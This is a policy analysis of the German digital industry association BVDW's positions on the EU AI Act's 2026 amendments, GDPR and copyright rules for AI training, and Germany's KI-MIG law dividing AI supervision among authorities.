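The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. Deployers got no transition period, but they do not have to label deepfakes made before 2 August. An agency that finished the face cream video in July could therefore run it in September without a label, though the Commission encourages labelling older material too.

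The BVDW's complaint about the timetable was justified. It expected the guidelines by the end of June, but the Commission published them only thirteen days before the duties began. An agency that planned its autumn campaigns in June could not have known that the guidelines would treat an invented person as an existing one. Bitkom (2026) had made the same complaint on 7 May, hours after the negotiators agreed on the changes, and also wanted later dates for deployers.

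Label fatigue is a weaker argument for delay, because the number of labels depends mainly on what the law covers, not on when it takes effect. Too many labels may well teach people to ignore them, as they ignore cookie banners, but delay helps only to the extent that uncertain firms would otherwise label everything to be safe. By that reasoning, the BVDW had a better target in the definition of a deepfake, which its March paper criticises without proposing an alternative.

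A delay would also have weakened consumer protection, because for six more months advertisers could have used AI-generated customers to recommend face cream without a label. The Commission justifies the duties by arguing that people can make informed decisions if they know that content comes from AI, and later labels would not help with decisions already made. The BVDW's 2023 survey suggests that its own members were not hostile to the principle.

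On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the code that the BVDW was waiting for, as announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Six months from then is 10 December, so the BVDW's formula would have produced the later date, 2 February 2027. Independent experts drafted the code, which has separate sections for providers and deployers.

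Signing the code is voluntary. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

Signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance, but it simplifies supervision because the authorities focus on whether signatories follow it. The European Commission expects firms that do not sign to show how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, so a small agency that declines to sign may still have to study the code.

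### Personal data for training

On the day it asked for later labelling dates, the BVDW published a paper on data protection, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der EU-Kommission des Digital Omnibus* (2026). The paper supports the Commission's plan for a new Article 88c in the GDPR, which would let companies train and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". This lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

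The BVDW wants two main changes to the draft. The draft would bar companies from relying on legitimate interest where other EU or national laws require consent, which the association fears would split the single market into 27 sets of rules. The BVDW also objects that the draft weighs only the interests of the company responsible for the data. If a developer trains a model that helps shops recommend products, the BVDW wants the shops' interests to count as well.

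The legal argument for counting third parties' interests is sound, because the GDPR's general rule on legitimate interest already includes them. But the change would strengthen only the case for using personal data. The more businesses benefit from a model, the harder it would be for a person whose data was used to train it to show that their own interests should prevail.

The BVDW also wants looser rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. The Commission's draft contains an exception for AI but requires developers to avoid collecting such data unintentionally. The association calls this technically impossible. It argues that a developer would have to search the data for illnesses to filter out every mention of them, and so would process more sensitive data than before.

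This difficulty is real, but developers can still take some steps, such as leaving out patient forums without examining each post. The BVDW's conclusion that the duty would make large public datasets unusable for AI holds only if "avoid" means avoiding every case.

Another of its proposals would affect much more than training. It would limit the special protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait or that a company actually uses to infer one. Advertising companies hold many records of visits to websites about topics such as diabetes. These records might lose that protection as long as nobody used them to draw conclusions about the visitors' health.

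### Copyright and the interests of publishers

A newspaper interview contains personal data about the person interviewed and is also a protected work, so a developer that wants to train on it has to comply with both data protection and copyright law. Permission to process the personal data does not cover copying the text.

EU copyright law lets AI developers rely on an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

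The BVDW's papers on the AI Act from August 2021 and March 2026 do not mention copyright, and none of the five main demands in its data protection paper concerns it. The 2023 survey showed that the BVDW's members care about copyright, but not whether they wanted stronger rights for publishers or easier access for developers.

The association took some part in the European debate on copyright and generative AI. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was the rapporteur, or lead author, of the Parliament's report on the subject. MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026), an independent copy of his declared meetings, lists the BVDW among more than 120 organisations for 1 September 2025. The same entry includes Google, Meta, several publishers and the German music rights society GEMA, but does not record what any of the organisations argued.

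Other entries suggest that copyright was not the BVDW's priority. Between late October 2024 and November 2025, its only separate meeting with Voss concerned the GDPR. Bitkom had three separate meetings with him on copyright and generative AI. The BDZV, the association of German newspaper and digital publishers, had four, one of them together with Axel Springer and the magazine publishers' association.

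The BVDW's membership may be part of the explanation. Publishers want control over their articles and payment for their use, while Google, which trains models, benefits from a broad exception. Moritz Holzgraefe, the vice president who moved from Axel Springer to YouTube, has worked for both sides. A firm position on opt-outs would probably anger some members, and publishers already have their own associations to argue their case.

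The BVDW represents publishers more clearly as sellers of advertising space than as owners of texts. Its data protection paper cites studies estimating that publishers could lose up to 70 percent of their revenue without data for advertising, and it defends their right to let readers choose between paying and consenting to data use.

Rights holders object to the TDM exception itself. An opt-out puts the burden on them rather than on those who want to use their material, and it often fails in practice. A photographer can reserve rights on her own website but has no control over the settings of the many other sites that show her pictures. She also earns nothing if she does not object.

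In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. The court held that models that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, and that the TDM exception did not cover those copies.

Agencies have interests on both sides of this dispute. Broad access to training data may give them better and cheaper tools, but if a generator reproduces a protected photograph in an advert, the agency that publishes it may infringe copyright. The European Commission points out that users of AI remain bound by intellectual property law even if they label their content. An agency may therefore prefer to pay more for a tool trained on licensed pictures, which would also earn photographers and publishers some money.

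## How does the BVDW want the AI Act changed and enforced now that it is law?

A month before the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act, the BVDW opposed large changes to it. Its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag eines Digitalpaket und -omnibus der Europäischen Kommission* (14 October 2025) warned that changing the Act's foundations would make it harder for firms to plan. The association wanted lawmakers to clarify vague terms, and it wanted companies to get clear guidelines, standard test procedures and digital tools. It also urged caution about postponing the Act's deadlines ("stopping the clock"), because firms that had already invested in compliance would see a return later, if at all.

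The Commission presented its proposal, Europäische Kommission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), on 19 November. Three weeks later, BVDW's *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025) welcomed the postponement of the high-risk duties. The association's demands then grew until March 2026. Leaving aside the labelling dates, they developed as follows:

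| Subject | October 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Caution about any delay | Delay welcome, with a binding timetable | Start only after standards exist, plus at least six months |
| Registration of exempt systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No registration |
| Staff training in AI | Not mentioned | No duty on firms | No duty on firms, but public training for everyone |
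| AI Office | Not mentioned | Binding procedures and risk-based supervision | Clear limits to its powers |
| Innovation mandate | Not mentioned | For the AI Office | For all EU and national regulators |
| Fraud detection in online shops | Not mentioned | Explicitly not high-risk | Not mentioned |

The BVDW did not explain why it had changed its mind about a delay. Its October argument was still valid in December, since a firm that had prepared early gained nothing from more time. But once the Commission had proposed a delay, many firms would probably have stopped preparing anyway, and the association may have accepted the delay for that reason.

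### High-risk duties without standards

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Many are general, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, turn them into concrete requirements. A firm that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a firm must decide for itself how thoroughly to check its training data, for example, and may learn only from an inspector that its checks fell short.

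The Commission wanted the duties to begin once it had decided that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines provided enough support. Without such a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The BVDW disliked these dates because the duties would apply even if the standards were still missing. It also objected that the Commission alone would decide when the support was sufficient, and that guidelines alone might be enough for the duties to begin.

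The association therefore asked in March for a "binding and predictable" timetable that depended on harmonised standards. These two wishes conflict because nobody can predict when the standards bodies will finish. The backstop dates were the only part of the Commission's plan that gave firms a final deadline. The BVDW's request for at least six months between the standards and the duties would help firms plan only once the standards existed.

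People assessed by these systems have good reason to oppose an open-ended delay. Companies help write the standards, so an industry could postpone its own duties by working slowly. Even if everyone worked in good faith, a job applicant would not know when protection would start. This objection is decisive against a timetable with no final date, but weaker against six months' notice.

The BVDW also wanted the EU to pass the delay as a separate law under the European Parliament's urgent procedure, because it feared negotiations on the whole package would run past the existing deadlines. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, only six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

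The EU made the two backstop dates fixed starting dates, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. This gave firms the predictable timetable the BVDW wanted, and Commission guidelines cannot bring the duties forward. But the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

### Systems that escape the high-risk category

Providers themselves assess whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk category, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required them to register exempt systems in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and the BVDW agreed, arguing that registration would burden firms that have many specialised AI applications without better protecting fundamental rights. Providers would still have to document their assessment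 and show it to an authority on request.

But an authority can only request an assessment of a system it knows about. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and wrongly calls this a narrow procedural task. Without the database entry, the authority may hear of the software only if someone complains, and rejected applicants rarely know which software sorted their applications. The entry also takes little extra work once the provider has written the assessment. The BVDW has a better case where a firm keeps changing dozens of small tools, but a shorter form would solve most of that problem.

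The association also warned against registration "through the back door", meaning excessive demands on the form or length of the assessment, or a duty to submit it in advance. These objections are reasonable if the authorities can find the systems another way.

In December the BVDW had asked for one more exemption. The Act already excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk entry on creditworthiness, but the association found the wording too unclear for online shops. It argued that shops must constantly update such systems and that a high-risk classification would make this practically impossible. But a system that blocks payment by invoice may be detecting fraud, assessing the customer's ability to pay, or both, and a blanket exemption would cover all three cases.

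### Who should train staff

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. The Commission proposed to shift this task to itself and the member states. The BVDW welcomed the proposal and wanted a guarantee that neither could order companies to run training.

The BVDW's reasons for opposing the duty in Article 4 changed between the two papers. In December it considered the duty unnecessary because other rules, such as the liability of managing directors, already covered the matter. In March it said that companies could not be sure they were complying with the duty, which was already creating liability risks. If the December argument is right, abolishing Article 4 would remove less of that risk than the March paper suggests.

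Employees who use AI to assess other people need to know where it fails. A recruiter who doesn't know that a tool can disadvantage applicants with gaps in their CVs will probably accept its ranking. Public courses would help, but they cannot cover the particular tool a recruiter uses. Few respondents to the BVDW's 2023 survey knew the Act in detail, which also suggests that the association's members would benefit from training.

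The association wanted the Commission and the member states to teach the wider public about AI. It also wanted Article 4 moved to the Act's chapter on innovation. The EU revised Article 4's duty on companies, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

### The AI Office and innovation

Under the omnibus proposal, the Commission's AI Office would have sole authority over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and over AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both the model and the system. A chatbot that Google builds on its own model would fall under the AI Office, while an agency's chatbot built on Google's model would stay with a national authority.

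The BVDW saw an advantage for companies that operate across the EU, which would deal with one authority instead of 27. But it worried about concentrating so much power in the Commission. It also feared that the AI Office and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would both examine the same product and reach different results. In December it asked for a binding implementing act because the procedures, deadlines and fees were still undefined. By March it wanted clear boundaries between the authorities, coordinated checks and fixed contacts for companies.

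Clear boundaries between authorities spare companies duplicate work, but they can leave the public with only one authority to rely on. If the AI Office is slow, a German authority that notices harm may have to wait for it to act. The BVDW also wanted the AI Office to advise companies and settle problems early. That would help companies comply, but the office might later hesitate to fine a company for something the two had discussed.

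CADE reports that the adopted omnibus clarifies the AI Office's responsibilities and expands its powers. The BVDW had asked for the clarification, but the expansion goes in the direction it had warned about.

The BVDW's most far-reaching demand was an "innovation mandate", a new rule obliging EU and national authorities to consider innovation, competitiveness and economic effects, as well as fundamental rights, whenever they apply the Act. The Act already offers sandboxes, real-world tests and help for small firms, but the BVDW argued that these have little connection with everyday supervision and that regulators without a wider mandate would become too cautious.

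If an authority found that a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants, such a mandate would require it to weigh the applicants' rights against the growth of the company that sells the tool. Lawmakers already weighed these interests when they decided which uses to regulate and how strictly. Authorities also have to act proportionately, so they should not ban a tool if a correction is enough. The mandate would therefore either add little or make enforcement more lenient. It might also make decisions less uniform, because authorities would disagree about economic effects as well as about the law.

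### How Germany divides the work

The Act leaves most supervision to the member states, so Germany needed a law to name its authorities. The BVDW wrote to the Economics Ministry about this as early as April 2024. Lobbyregister's *Etablierung einer praxinahen behördlichen Aufsichtsstruktur für den EU AI Act* (2024) describes the letter's aim as a workable supervisory structure focused on opportunities. The entry now links this aim to government bill 21/4594, which became the KI-MIG.

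By October 2025 there was a draft, and the BVDW feared that so many authorities would disagree about who was responsible and compete for scarce AI specialists. It doubted that the 129 posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) by 2027 would be enough, or that the agency could fill them. It also thought that data protection authorities might struggle with product regulation.

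Yet the BVDW also wanted the state media authorities, which already oversee private broadcasters and online media, to supervise AI in those fields. The request makes sense for the BVDW's publishers, who know these authorities, but it would add to the fragmentation that the association criticised.

The final law, printed in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides supervision like this:

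| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Any system without a special rule, such as an agency's chatbot | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | The federal or state authority that already supervises the product |
| AI that banks, insurers and similar firms use in regulated financial business | Mostly BaFin, the financial regulator |
| High-risk AI for policing, borders, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
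| AI used by the states' own public bodies | Authorities named by state law |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities named by state law |

KoKIVO, the new coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, advises the other authorities on difficult cases. It also works towards uniform answers to legal questions that concern all of them, but it cannot order them to adopt an answer.

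### One advertising tool, two authorities

Suppose a software company sells a tool that chooses which job adverts appear on a newspaper's website, based on the article's subject and the region the reader connects from. Because the tool places targeted job adverts, whether it is exempt from the high-risk category may depend on whether it profiles readers. Lawyers could argue about whether using a reader's region counts as profiling.

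The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the software company. The newspaper's publisher uses the tool for advertising in a media service, so an authority named by state law probably supervises the publisher. If the Bundesnetzagentur finds no profiling but the state authority does, the same tool is ordinary software for the software company and a high-risk system for the publisher. The publisher would then need information that the software company believes it has no duty to provide. Another state's authority might agree with the software company.

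The BVDW wants KoKIVO to settle such questions for everyone. In October 2025 it had already asked for binding decisions and for the Bundesnetzagentur to be able to set guidelines for the other authorities. BVDW's *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2026), dated 9 April, suggests a formal procedure in which all the authorities could take part, covering matters such as classification, inspection criteria and the boundary with data protection law. KoKIVO would publish the result, and every authority would have to apply it, including those that had chosen not to take part.

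The paper no longer includes doubts about the data protection authorities' abilities or mentions a power for the Bundesnetzagentur to set guidelines. It also asks for comparable contact points in every state, a public list of the responsible authorities, and advice services with clear deadlines. These smaller requests would help the publisher find the right office, but only a common decision would ensure that the publisher and its supplier get the same answer.

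### Authorities that KoKIVO could not easily bind

Germany's constitution limits how far the federal government can direct the states' administrations. A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024) recommended giving AI supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur but found that centralising it completely would require a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the states. The BVDW replies that the states would keep their powers because their authorities would help make the decisions, but its paper does not explain what would happen if a state authority were outvoted.

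The states were willing to give up some of their powers. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents them, asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products too (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). Recommendations from Bundesrat committees, available from the Bundestag, favoured giving tasks to the federal level for a limited time so that the states would not build duplicate structures. The final law nevertheless left products with their existing supervisors. Some of the fragmentation was therefore a federal choice that the constitution probably did not require.

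Media supervision is harder to centralise because it has to remain independent of the state. Otherwise a government could put pressure on newspapers and broadcasters through their regulator. A federal agency that tells media regulators how to treat a newspaper's AI comes close to giving the government this influence, even if the question is technical. The BVDW accepts that KoKIVO must respect the regulators' independence. But if media authorities could ignore KoKIVO's decisions, the publisher and the software company might still get different answers, and publishers are among the BVDW's core members.

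EU law also protects the independence of data protection authorities. The KI-MIG requires the AI supervisors to involve them when a case touches on data protection, but KoKIVO could not bind them on how to interpret the GDPR. It would face a similar problem with the independent chamber for policing and justice, which may not take instructions from anyone under the text published in the Bundesgesetzblatt.

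The BVDW is right about the problem, but binding decisions would fail or need exceptions where independence matters most. A weaker rule, requiring any authority that departs from a KoKIVO recommendation to publish its reasons, might achieve much of what the BVDW wants. It would discourage careless differences without letting a federal agency overrule a media regulator.

### What the Bundestag decided

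Other business groups shared the complaint about complexity. On 1 April, DIHK (2026) called parts of the supervisory structure opaque. The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, including people from Bitkom, the German AI Association, the consumer federation vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but nobody from the BVDW.

Consumers need uniform decisions less urgently than companies do, because most will never compare the rulings of two authorities. They mainly need to know where to complain. The KI-MIG lets them send any complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward it to the right authority and tell them which one it is. The committee wrote into the law that this service must be accessible and easy to use.

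It did not give KoKIVO binding powers. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lets the centre offer training and inspection recommendations on its own initiative, and provides for a committee in which federal and state authorities discuss actual cases. The report describes the recommendations and the discussions as non-binding. With the job advert tool, the two authorities would have to talk to each other but could still disagree.

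The BVDW had more success with its smaller requests. The Bundesnetzagentur must publish the authorities' contact details on its website, and the states may name a single contact point for media cases, though only for dealings with KoKIVO and the complaints office. The committee also wanted the agency to measure how effective and practical its advice is. A company may treat its plan to test a high-risk system in real conditions as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

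In the committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The AfD, whose criticism resembled the BVDW's, objected to dividing responsibility among six federal and 16 state authorities and put the extra cost at 49 million euros a year.

The Greens and the Left worried more about independence and fundamental rights. The Left objected that the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice presidents also run the supposedly independent chamber. Like the BVDW, the Greens thought some questions needed a binding answer, but they wanted data protection authorities to give it, in guidelines that would bind the AI supervisors on data protection questions.

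The Bundestag scheduled its final debate on the law for 11 June (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and ntv reported the next morning that the law had passed (*Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). The Bundesrat had cleared it by 10 July, when the association of Germany's technical inspection companies called for the authorities to build up their capacity quickly (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-MIG*, 2026). The law appeared in the federal gazette on 28 July. The next day, the Bundesnetzagentur announced that it was taking up its central role in implementing the AI Act immediately (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026).

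The government must review the new structure within 18 months and again within three years, and the second review must consider companies' views of it. The first review is due by early 2028, only weeks after the duties for listed high-risk uses begin, so it will contain little evidence on whether the authorities classify such systems differently.
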